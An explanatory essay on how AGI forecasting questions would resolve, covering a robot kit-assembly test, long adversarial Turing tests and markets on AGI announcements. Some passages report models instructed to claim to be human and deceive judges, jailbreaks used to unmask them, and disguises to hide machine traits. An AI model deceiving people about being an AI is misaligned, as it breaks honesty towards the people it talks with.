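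The length of the job matters most. If 40% of attempts at the chair get through all seven stages, the average chance of getting through one stage is about 88%. Suppose that the Ferrari takes 200 steps (an invented figure, and probably a low one) and that the robot can't repair its mistakes. At 88% per step, it would practically never finish. For an even chance, it would need to succeed at about 99.65% of steps, failing about 35 times less often than it did on the chair, where magnets helped with assembly.

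This is less hopeless because a single success is enough, so a patient team could keep trying. A robot that gets about 97.7% of steps right would have a 1% chance of finishing an attempt, and a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But each attempt might take days and use up a kit.

The other is recovery. A robot that failed 12% of its steps but noticed and fixed 97% of those failures would also have a roughly even chance of completing 200 steps. People build models this way, fumbling constantly but picking the screw up again. Ma and colleagues saw some of this in their robot, which let go of a badly gripped seat panel and gripped it again, probably because the human operator had done the same in the demonstrations.

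*JARVIS* (October 2026) comes closest to testing the other half of the problem, which is building from a manual that the system hasn't practised on. It gives AI models wordless picture instructions for Lego structures and has them write programs that control a simulated arm. Most of the 50 tasks involve adding a few bricks to a partly built structure. Scores range from 0 to 100, with partial credit, and a brick counts towards completion if it ends up within 5 cm of the right place, a distance longer than most bricks.

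The best of nine models scored 17.39. A closer analysis of three models found that they averaged 40 points on tasks that required adding one or two bricks to a small structure, 18 on tasks with three to five bricks, and 4.4 on tasks that required adding six or more bricks to a large structure.

The models had trouble following the manual as well as controlling the arm. In a test of planning alone, the best one correctly identified only about a quarter of the required steps. The models were even worse at recovering from errors. In 25 tasks where the researchers introduced an error, the average score rose from 54.73 to 55.14 after the model tried to correct it, and only eight tasks improved. Letting the models reflect on a failed attempt and try again didn't reliably help either.

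These results probably understate what the best systems of October 2026 can do. Most of the nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra, which has since won *NetHack*, isn't among them. The models also worked mainly from a camera that pointed straight down, which must make it hard to judge the height of a stack of bricks. But a newer model would have to improve enormously to go from assembling a few Lego bricks to assembling a kit with hundreds of parts and real screws.

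Other work addresses narrower parts of the problem. *Fabrica* (2025) uses two robot arms to assemble objects with five to nine parts, including a six-part car, following a plan that a computer works out in minutes. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) describes a policy that learned to fit parts together on 90 assemblies, then learned ten new ones with much less data than a policy starting from scratch. It ended up better than a specialist policy on two of the ten. A robot would need this kind of transfer for a kit in which nearly every part is different, although each of these assemblies is a single insertion. No published result comes close to passing the Ferrari test as written.

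### Which test will be met last

The robot test is arguably the binding criterion, because the benchmarks are now easy and language models are good at conversation and getting better, while robots can't yet build a chair with its screws. Forecasts about similar robot tasks offer weak support for this view. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had a median of 13 August 2030, three months before the strong question's present median, but it had only 19 forecasters. The forecasters listed the need for millimetre-scale precision with several components at once as a reason for delay.

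Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece* requires the robot to build a new Lego set from the manual. In March 2026 its headline date, a mean, was June 2034, but the prices for individual years implied a median in 2029. Only a few people had traded on it. Forecasters have been hopeful about robots before. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* had a median of September 2026. The *JARVIS* scores from January 2025 make that date look early.

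The Turing test could instead be the last to be passed. A system has to withstand two hours of questioning by a hostile expert, and the judges can send photographs and recordings as well as text. As with the weak question, somebody also has to organise the test, whereas a company whose robot could build the model Ferrari would want to publicise it quickly. Systems may therefore be able to pass the Turing test before the robot test, but the Turing test result may still be published later.

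Another reply depends on the words "or the equivalent". The administrators can accept a different object, and the same criterion allows "a sufficiently similar demonstration". Lego sells a 1:8 Ferrari with 3,778 pieces, far more than most kits that use screws, but the pieces click together, so a robot could build it without a screwdriver. A lenient administrator could accept this as equivalent because the robot would have followed a long manual and handled small parts accurately. A strict one could object that fasteners are half the difficulty. This choice alone could move the resolution date by years.

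The most important reply is that better software could speed up robotics a great deal. There is good evidence that software is the main limit on current robots. The operator who recorded the demonstrations for Ma and colleagues assembled the chair with the same arms and grippers that the policy used, so the hardware was adequate. A better training method improved the policy from 48% to 80% in simulation. In *JARVIS*, more convenient commands for the arm nearly doubled the models' average score, from 7.88 to 14.71. AI systems that are good at programming and research could presumably find many more such improvements.

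But robots also learn from physical practice, which takes time however good the programming is. More practice of the same type also brings diminishing returns. When Ma and colleagues doubled the number of demonstrations from a quarter of their set to half, average success rose by 18 points, and doubling it again added 12. Hardware may matter more for small screws than it did for the chair, because many robots have little sense of touch. Simulation saves some of the practice time, but screws are difficult to simulate, which is partly why the researchers used magnets.

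Some of the usual pessimism about robots doesn't apply to the strong question. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy Lee suggests that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots. The question requires only one robot, which can be expensive and fragile and doesn't have to be humanoid.

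The robot test still seems most likely to be met last. Published results are so far from the target that even rapid progress would take some time to reach it, whereas a model that passes a two-hour Turing test may already be close. The argument about publication makes this conclusion less certain, and a generous reading of "equivalent" could reverse it.

The unified-system clause could further delay resolution even after separate systems have passed every test. Rivière and Denain describe companies that use a general language model to decide what a robot should do, while other software controls its movements. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, has connected its machines to OpenAI's models in this way. If such a language model also passed the Turing test, its developers could say that it was a single system using a robot as a tool. A critic could say that the language model and the movement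 software are two systems, because the movement software is highly specialised.

### Whether a robot belongs in the definition

Many definitions of AGI don't require physical abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, an undated post on Scott Alexander's blog, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This definition makes the Ferrari test irrelevant. A system that could do the work of most lawyers, programmers and accountants would transform the economy even if it couldn't pick up a screw, and the strong question would stay open while that happened. It also seems odd to require manual skill of a machine, since people who can't use their hands are no less intelligent for it.

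The argument from disability is weaker than it looks, because the criteria let developers supply whatever robotic hands they like. The test then depends on the ability to use those hands, which is largely a matter of perception, planning and learning. A person with a remote control can make a clumsy robot do things that its own software can't, so the software must lack something like intelligence. Defenders of the robot test can add that most written exams eventually end up in the training data, while physical tasks vary with each attempt, for example in where a dropped screw lands.

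Whether the robot test matters also depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who wants to know when office jobs will change should ignore it, but it is relevant to when AI could manage without people, since power stations and chip factories need manual work. Lee makes this point in the Asterisk conversation, where he argues that a replacement for humans would need humanoid robots.

Leaving out the robot test doesn't guarantee an earlier date. Alexander's definition of AGI has no physical test, yet he gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034, later than the strong question's median of November 2030. Different people made the two forecasts at different times, but the comparison still makes sense because his definition requires doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which takes months of dependable work in thousands of occupations. The strong question doesn't test that, so a system could hold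 a good conversation, pass two old exams and build a model car but do an accountant's job poorly.

The opposite complaint is that the strong question is too easy, which is the subject of a Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The market resolves when the strong question does, and it resolves YES if its creator thinks it would be absurd to call the system that met the criteria AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether anything other than scale and resources would stop the system from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war. In April 2026 the market's probability of YES was 76%, though hardly anyone had traded.

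## Questions that rest on a long adversarial Turing test

The strong question combines a two-hour Turing test with three other tests. Three further forecasts depend on a long Turing test alone: a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor that runs until 2029, a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett, and Manifold's *AGI When?*, which lists the other two as possible protocols. Their rules differ enough that a machine could pass one test and fail another based on the same conversations.

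### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if he loses. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*.

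A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and those two members choose the third. The committee then picks three judges and three "human foils", who try to come across as human. The foils must be strangers to the judges, but neither group needs any expertise. Each judge chats by text for two hours with the computer and two hours with each foil, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories.

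To pass, the computer must get at least two of the three judges to declare it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils.

A full session has at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. The committee would have to choose a standard, and its choice could decide the bet. If no medians tied, even a perfect imitator would finish in the top two of four only half the time (ties count in its favour, so its real chance is higher). At 50% per trial, it would pass at least one of three trials in 88% of sessions, but all three in only 13%.

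Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call a session before the final one in 2029. A committee member who calls an early session has to find the money for it, and the foundation doesn't have to run more than two of these. The rules don't specify who pays for the final session, but presumably the foundation would. Three trials take 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils', so at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour the participants would cost $12,600, less than the stake.

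The rules require the judges and foils to be humans whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and they give using an external computer as an example of enhancement. This sensibly stops a foil from pasting in a chatbot's answers, but on a strict reading it also stops a judge from looking up an answer or asking another AI system for good trick questions.

### Barnett's question and Manifold's market

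Barnett had already written a Metaculus question about the bet itself, Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In July 2022 he opened a separate question about any "long, informed, adversarial" test, and defined each word:

- A test is long if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- It is informed if every judge and every human participant has an expert's understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
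- It is adversarial if the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI and the human participants try in good faith to show that they are human. Everyone involved should want the AI to lose.

The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. The question doesn't set the number of judges or participants, and it allows any medium in which people can communicate in natural language. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a published test was well designed and free of cheating, but nobody is responsible for organising or paying for one.

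In the bet, each judge gets two hours with each candidate. Barnett's two-hour rule mentions only the time that the AI spends with "judges", so a panel of six might satisfy it by sharing a single two-hour session, with 20 minutes each.

The passing score is even looser. Barnett's example has five human participants, and the AI passes if at least half the judges pick a human as the impostor. A judge guessing at random among the six candidates would pick the AI one time in six. The AI could therefore pass even if judges identified it three times as often as chance would predict.

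Manifold's *AGI When?* has no protocol of its own and lists the bet and Barnett's question as proposals, in draft criteria that may change. One trader understood "high quality" to mean AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as foils, and hours for each interview, but neither proposal requires that combination. Because the market depends only on whether a capable system exists, nobody has to organise or pay for a test, and the market's creator may have to judge a machine that has passed by one proposal's standard and failed by the other's.

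That could easily happen. Suppose three judges rank a computer and three foils, from 1 for the least human to 4 for the most human, and each judge takes the candidate in last place to be the machine. (The votes are invented.)

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

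The computer passes under Barnett's rule because Judges 1 and 2, a majority of the three, both rated it as more human than one of the three foils. It fails under the rules of the bet because its median rank is below those of all three foils, although it met the first requirement by fooling two judges.

Researchers usually score these tests by comparing the machine with one person at a time. To pass, it should win about half the comparisons. The computer here clearly fails, winning two out of nine, or 22%. In the experiments described below, a simple chatbot from the 1960s did about as well, winning 23%.

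With three judges and three foils, any computer that meets the bet's ranking requirement also satisfies Barnett's rule, because it must have avoided last place with at least two judges, and his rule requires no more than that. His scoring is therefore easier than the bet's, so whatever makes his question hard must come from the experts.

### The nearest experiments

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the best-known recent trial, in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they did real people. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a version with longer conversations.

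The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge questioned a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation was eight messages long.

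GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The same instructions raised the win rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 38% to 56%. The researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, to check that the judges were paying attention, and it won 23% of the time.

For the longer version, 205 new participants from Prolific played 396 games that all lasted the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it and won 59% of its games. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Jones and Bergen reasonably conclude that time pressure doesn't explain the original result, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. In the five-minute games with Prolific participants, which are the right comparison, Llama had won 65% and ELIZA 27%. Both rates fell by about ten points in the longer games, though given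 the number of games, either drop could be chance.

The longest recent games took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones, because models learn from much less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description that human participants had received and had it write its own instructions. In the 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

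This comes closer to two hours than any test by Jones and Bergen, but its length overstates how much questioning took place. Each participant was judging one game while answering questions in another, and the median judge asked only five questions. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages each. The Finnish sample is also small enough that, if the three undecided judges are left out, the results are compatible with judges who can identify the human two times in three.

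Models do much worse when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged human speakers of English to be human 87% of the time, compared with 38% for the best of 11 speech systems. Most of those systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better. The bet is limited to text, but Barnett's question permits speech, so an organiser's choice of medium could determine whether a machine passes.

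As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial that combines two-hour interviews with expert judges. Jones and Bergen suggest both as future work.

### From fifteen minutes to two hours

In 2002, Kapor argued against the machine because it would have to impersonate a human convincingly. These experiments show that current models can do this with strangers for 15 minutes, with human-like tone, humour and typing errors. If they failed a longer test, it would be for some reason other than not sounding human.

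It is harder to tell how the models would do over two hours. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a judge would exchange about 175 messages with each candidate, roughly half of them questions. To illustrate with invented error rates, a model with a 1% chance of giving itself away with each answer would get through the 11 questions of a 15-minute game undetected about 90% of the time, and through the 88 questions of a two-hour game about 41% of the time. With a 3% chance per answer, those figures are 72% and 7%. Models with similar results in a short test could therefore differ widely in a long one.

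The calculation assumes that judges keep asking useful questions and notice mistakes, but some evidence suggests they don't. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to distinguish real online discussions from ones written by a model. Longer threads weren't significantly easier to identify, and with threads of 16 posts people did little better than chance, perhaps because their attention wandered. But those people could only read, while a judge who can ask questions can return to something a candidate mentioned an hour earlier and check whether the candidate's account is still consistent.

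The judges' knowledge may matter more than the length of the test. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Two of the rarer approaches worked best: typing something bizarre, such as random letters, and using a "jailbreak", a message intended to override a model's instructions. An expert judge would probably try these approaches first.

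Participants who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them, which seems to favour the machines. But this is weak evidence about experts, because a sample of students and online workers probably included few people who study the failures of AI for a living. Specialists can notice things that others miss. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

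The human participants would also be different. In the experiments so far, the model has competed with people who had no particular skill at proving they were human. Barnett requires experts who know how models fail and want this one to lose. They could deliberately behave in ways that a model can't, and when they did so convincingly, the machine would look worse by comparison. The bet has no such requirement, so its foils could be as easy to beat as the people on Prolific.

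Kurzweil doesn't accept short tests. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that Turing thought 15 minutes would be enough, and that he disagrees. (Jones and Bergen put Turing's figure at five minutes.) In 2014 the organisers of a trial announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Although the claim would have helped his side of the bet, Kurzweil objected that five minutes made it easy to fool naive judges, as The Daily Dot reported. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

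### Why these questions may resolve late or oddly

Barnett's question requires someone to recruit two kinds of expert, hold the test and publish the results. A laboratory could easily afford this but has little to gain, because a failure would be embarrassing and a success would show that its product can deceive specialists for hours. University researchers are more likely to do it, and Jones and Bergen already have the software. The bet at least sets a date by which somebody must hold a session, though a machine that could have passed in 2027 might not be tested until 2029.

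Another obstacle is that developers train their models to admit that they are AI. One trader on *AGI When?* argued that nobody would train a model to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet. In the experiments, written instructions were enough to make commercial models claim to be human, which mostly answers this objection. Jones calls the test "a game about lying" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and thinks the models are very good at it. A newer model might refuse to keep up the lie for two hours, especially if a judge pressed it, but an organiser could instead use a model like Llama, which anyone can download and retrain.

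A machine can also give itself away by knowing too much, such as the population of Norway, or by answering too fast. Jones and Bergen found that verdicts based on a witness's *lack* of knowledge were among the most accurate, and they delayed the models' messages to hide their speed. Segersven and Henttonen had the model match the length of the human's answers. In a test for the bet, whoever enters the computer would have to devise such disguises and keep them up through 18 hours of interviews, since three judges interview the computer for two hours each in each of the three trials.

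Half of the Finnish judges began by looking at language, and many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Judgements based on language were wrong more often than right, while those based on the known habits and limits of language models did best. Presumably, judges will learn to drop the cues that fail and developers will remove the habits that give their models away, so the same protocol could be easier or harder to pass in 2029 than it is now. Barnett's question requires its experts to understand *contemporary* AI, so each new model faces judges who have studied the one before.

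The bet could also end without a test if either man conceded. A trader on *AGI When?* thought this was the best chance of resolving any of these questions, because Kapor might concede if he decided that machines were clever enough, or Kurzweil might if nobody would build one to deceive. A concession would presumably settle a market on who wins, such as *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* It wouldn't settle Barnett's question, which requires a report that a machine passed a test.

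Forecasters seem to weigh these obstacles very differently. In October 2025, 525 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the test in the bet before 2030. A Manifold market on the same test stood at 52% the following month, according to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

Metaculus reported that the median for Barnett's question was 4 December 2028 in February 2025, and that October the median on its site was 10 May 2029. The median moved later even though Jones and Bergen published their first results, the most impressive on a Turing test to date, in between. Forecasters may have thought that a five-minute test with lay judges was weak evidence of how a model would do in a two-hour test with experts. Or they may not have looked at the question again, as only four people joined it in those eight months.

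*AGI When?* moved much further. Its headline year on Manifold, which is a mean, rose from 2032 in December 2025 to 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in May. The scale ends at 2049, so if the other years averaged 2030, a mean of 2046 would imply a probability of about 84% for "2049 or later". Machines didn't get worse at conversation over those months, but traders may have decided that the market would never resolve because nobody holds the test, or a few of them may have moved the price with large bets.

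### Imitation and intelligence

The usual complaint about the Turing test, that it measures imitation, is largely right for short tests with lay judges. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but without a persona it won 21% of its games, slightly fewer than ELIZA did. Giving GPT-4.5 a character to play doubled its win rate without making it more intelligent. Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make.

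Some judges took ELIZA, a 1960s program, for the human because it was rude, which they didn't expect of an AI system. In those games, the test wasn't measuring much intelligence.

Defenders of the long test reply that a machine that copied only the surface of conversation would fail during two hours with an expert. A judge can set a chess problem, teach the candidate a newly invented game, ask for a proof and then question its third line, or describe a family quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Turing wanted the questions to range over almost every field of human endeavour, and a judge can test nearly any skill that people can express in writing. Kurzweil likewise writes that "with the right rules" the test is the right assessment of human-level intelligence.

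This reply works well for machines that pass. But the judges are comparing the machine with the human participants, so it only has to match them at chess or proofs. If the participants are ordinary people, most of them will fail to produce the proof, and a machine that succeeds would stand out. Expert questions therefore reveal only where the machine is worse than the participants.

The reply doesn't work for machines that fail. A system might lose because it couldn't follow the invented game or because it followed it too quickly, and the judges' votes would be the same either way. The first explanation would have been the natural one in 2002, but the second is becoming more plausible for the models of 2026, which win mathematics medals and finish long video games. So although a pass would be strong evidence of broad ability, the lack of one is weak evidence that the ability is missing. The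 question will therefore tend to resolve later than the ability it is meant to detect appears.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues instead that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. On that view, the test should measure the judges' opinion, and it is no objection that they can be fooled. This approach suits a question about how society will treat machines, but is less useful for a question about what work they can do.

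A two-hour conversation also leaves out work that takes longer. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" to address this. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, and the test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, has a computer with internet access, a browser and video calls. This would test useful ability better than a personal interview does, but each trial would take days of a professional's time, and nobody has yet recruited the people needed even for a two-hour test.

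## Markets on whether a company will announce AGI

An announcement market resolves on what a company says about AGI. The evidence is a press release or a quotation, so the resolver doesn't have to judge a machine and nobody has to organise a Turing test. This removes the delay that makes the long Turing tests so hard to forecast. But a company can choose when to announce AGI, or never do so. It can also say something that falls just short of an announcement, as OpenAI's president did in September 2026.

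### The three rules

Polymarket's contract covers only OpenAI and runs until 31 December 2026. ClearMarket, a site that tracks prediction markets, gives the full rule in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). The contract pays out if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" announces that OpenAI has created an AGI. The main source for resolving it is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but a "consensus of credible reporting" also counts.

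The rule for Kalshi's OpenAI series is one sentence long and doesn't mention representatives or the press. It requires only an announcement, so a false claim would also pay out. Solflare nevertheless lists the series under a title about when OpenAI will *achieve* AGI. The US regulator's register, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), gives Kalshi's contract a more accurate title, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?"

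Kalshi's any-company series accepts announcements from more sources but is much stricter about their wording. Solflare's copy of the rule excludes "AGI-level", "near-AGI", "AGI-like" and "toward AGI". The announcement must also come after Kalshi issued the market, so a later contract can't resolve on an earlier statement.

| | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
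| Who must speak | OpenAI or an official representative | OpenAI | Any publicly traded company, or a private one that at least two of the listed news sources have covered |
| What they must announce | That OpenAI has created an AGI | That OpenAI has attained AGI | Explicitly, that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI |
| Evidence | Official information from OpenAI, and a consensus of credible reporting | OpenAI | The company, US securities filings and 19 news outlets |
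| Deadlines | End of 2026 | Several, including the end of 2029 | Several, including the end of 2030 |

None of these rules defines AGI or requires anyone to check the claim. If a well-known company officially and explicitly called ordinary software AGI, the any-company series would presumably resolve to Yes.

ClearMarket gives Polymarket's rule a C for clarity, partly because the rule uses several sources and has no way to settle a conflict between them. Orrery, another tracking site, rated the risk of a resolution problem as low in May 2026 on its page *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. The C now looks like the better assessment, because the press and OpenAI's own launch material conflicted in September.

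### Huang's remark in March

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had been achieved. Polymarket's contract reportedly rose from 15% to 30%, although it is about OpenAI and nothing Huang said could resolve it.

If the price did double, it soon fell again. On 3 April, Kalshi traders put 15% on an OpenAI announcement before 2027, which is nearly the same event. Polymarket's price was 14% on 11 May, according to Orrery, and 12% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket. In late 2025, The Information had found prices of 11% to 15% for 2026 on the two platforms. These prices don't settle whether there was a brief jump in March, but they show Huang's remark had no lasting effect.

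A small rise would have been reasonable, because OpenAI might find it easier to claim AGI once another famous company had used the word, or might want to answer a rival's claim. But it is hard to see how this could double the probability. If the jump happened, it is more likely that somebody bought shares after reading a headline and didn't check the rule.

Kalshi's any-company series was more relevant because it covered Nvidia. But the rule requires a company to officially announce that it has achieved AGI itself, and a remark that AGI has been achieved doesn't identify who achieved it. Kalshi apparently didn't count the remark. PredictMarketCap shows that on 28 March traders still put the chance of an announcement before 2031 at 62%, and the series was still trading in June.

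### Brockman's remarks in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, talked about AGI at a press briefing for the launch, and reporters picked out different sentences:

- "I think we're there," he said, after leaving it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, takes the quotation from the Washington Post.
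- "I think it might be about this model," he said about whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Both quotations are in Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, which adds that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI.
- A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this exchange from the technology site The New Stack.

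Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch material for GPT-6 Astra. A few days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" on a podcast and said he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

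The case for resolving Polymarket's question YES is fairly good. OpenAI's president is surely an official representative, and he was speaking at the company's launch briefing. The rule doesn't require a written statement or the word "formally". Asked about AGI, he said "we're there", and several outlets put the arrival of AGI in their headlines. Someone could also use his answer about the contract to argue that, if OpenAI no longer has a formal procedure for declaring AGI, its president telling the press is about as official as a declaration can get.

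The case for NO is that Brockman gave a tentative opinion and left readers to decide for themselves, whereas a company announcing a new product would say that it exists. His "we" could also mean the world, especially since he talked about an era, and the rule requires a statement that OpenAI has created an AGI. When a reporter asked him directly whether this was a formal declaration, he didn't say yes, which makes NO a slightly better answer than YES.

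The arguments about Kalshi's OpenAI series are much the same, but the case for YES is weaker because OpenAI is the rule's only source. A resolver who looked at the launch material would find no announcement. However, Brockman was speaking for OpenAI at the briefing, and it would be strange to count the same words in a blog post but not when the company's president said them to journalists. The title in the regulator's register also favours YES, because "I think we're there" is easier to call a claim than an announcement, although the rule itself uses the word "announces".

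The answer for Kalshi's any-company series is fairly clearly NO. For a YES, Brockman would have had to state explicitly that OpenAI had achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "We're there" only means that in the context of the conversation, and "the AGI era" is about as vague as the phrases that the rule excludes. The best argument for YES is that Axios, one of Kalshi's listed sources, published Fried's report that OpenAI has "reached AGI" in Brockman's opinion. But "reached" is Fried's word, in a sentence about what Brockman personally believes.

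Since OpenAI is a company, the any-company series should be at least as likely to pay out as the OpenAI series for the same deadline. The difference in wording means this isn't guaranteed, because Kalshi could decide, without contradicting itself, that OpenAI had announced AGI but that no company had explicitly done so.

Nobody seems to have reported a dispute, clarification or payout on any of the three contracts since 3 September. On Polymarket, someone would first have to propose that the contract had resolved, and ClearMarket's record shows that only approved accounts can do so for this contract.

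A ruling that Brockman's remarks don't count wouldn't settle the contracts as NO, because OpenAI could still make a clearer statement before the deadline. This makes the price after 3 September hard to interpret. Suppose, using invented figures, that traders see a 20% chance that the remarks will count and, if they don't, a 10% chance of a proper announcement by the end of the year. The contract should then trade at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, and most of that price would reflect how traders expect "announces" to be interpreted.

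That word matters a great deal on Kalshi. In April, traders put only a 44% chance on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, so the median date was later than that. If Kalshi accepted the remarks, every OpenAI contract open on 3 September would pay out, and the date would move more than three years earlier, to September 2026, because of how one sentence was interpreted.

### Looser questions from 2025

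Manifold users had already tried several other wordings. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* came from a prediction on the *Hard Fork* podcast. It would have resolved YES if OpenAI or a top executive "such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman" claimed to have achieved AGI. Brockman's remarks would very probably have met this rule, which names him and requires only a claim. But he made them 20 months after the podcast, and the question covered only 2025.

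*Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* set a still lower bar for the same year. In trades that seem to date from early 2025, its price was between 25% and 32%, while one trade on the question about a claim moved that question's price from 23% to 15%. The looser question should have the higher price, since any claim would also satisfy it. The difference is only a rough guide to the effect of the wording, because the trades weren't simultaneous. One trader asked whether "the stuff about strawberries" would have counted as a hint, which shows why "hint" is a bad word to put in a rule.

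The market *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* accepted press releases, blog posts and statements from key executives, but only "on release". In July 2025 its price was 9%, with a total of 288 mana traded. OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month without calling it AGI, and Metaculus resolved its own question on the subject as No. Under the same rule for Astra, Brockman's remarks would have met the conditions on timing and speaker, and the dispute would have been over whether he "stated" that the model had achieved AGI.

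These earlier results don't tell us much about the current contracts, because three of the obstacles to an announcement in 2025 have since changed. At that time, GPT-5 was a much weaker model, OpenAI's executives weren't yet talking about an "AGI era", and declaring AGI would have had consequences under the company's agreement with Microsoft.

### The Microsoft agreement

Under their 2019 partnership, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI as soon as possible, to regain control of its technology, and Microsoft had a reason to make such a declaration difficult.

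In 2023 the companies agreed to define AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to documents obtained by The Information and described in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'*. This is easier to check than most definitions, but it has little to do with intelligence, since a very capable system could fall short if competitors cut their prices. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a contractual dispute was almost inevitable because so much money was involved and outsiders knew so little about the terms.

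In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement under which outside experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

That arrangement seems to have ended two months later. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would go on paying it at an unchanged rate until the end of 2030, up to an overall limit, and that these payments were "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* gives the same terms. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, the payments are 20% of revenue.

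The phrase about technology progress doesn't mention AGI or the experts, so readers had to infer its meaning. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, "as far as I can tell". Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded the same without the hedge. Brockman's reply in September that the term no longer had a contractual trigger supports their conclusion. Descriptions of the agreement in which a panel still verifies any declaration are therefore almost certainly out of date.

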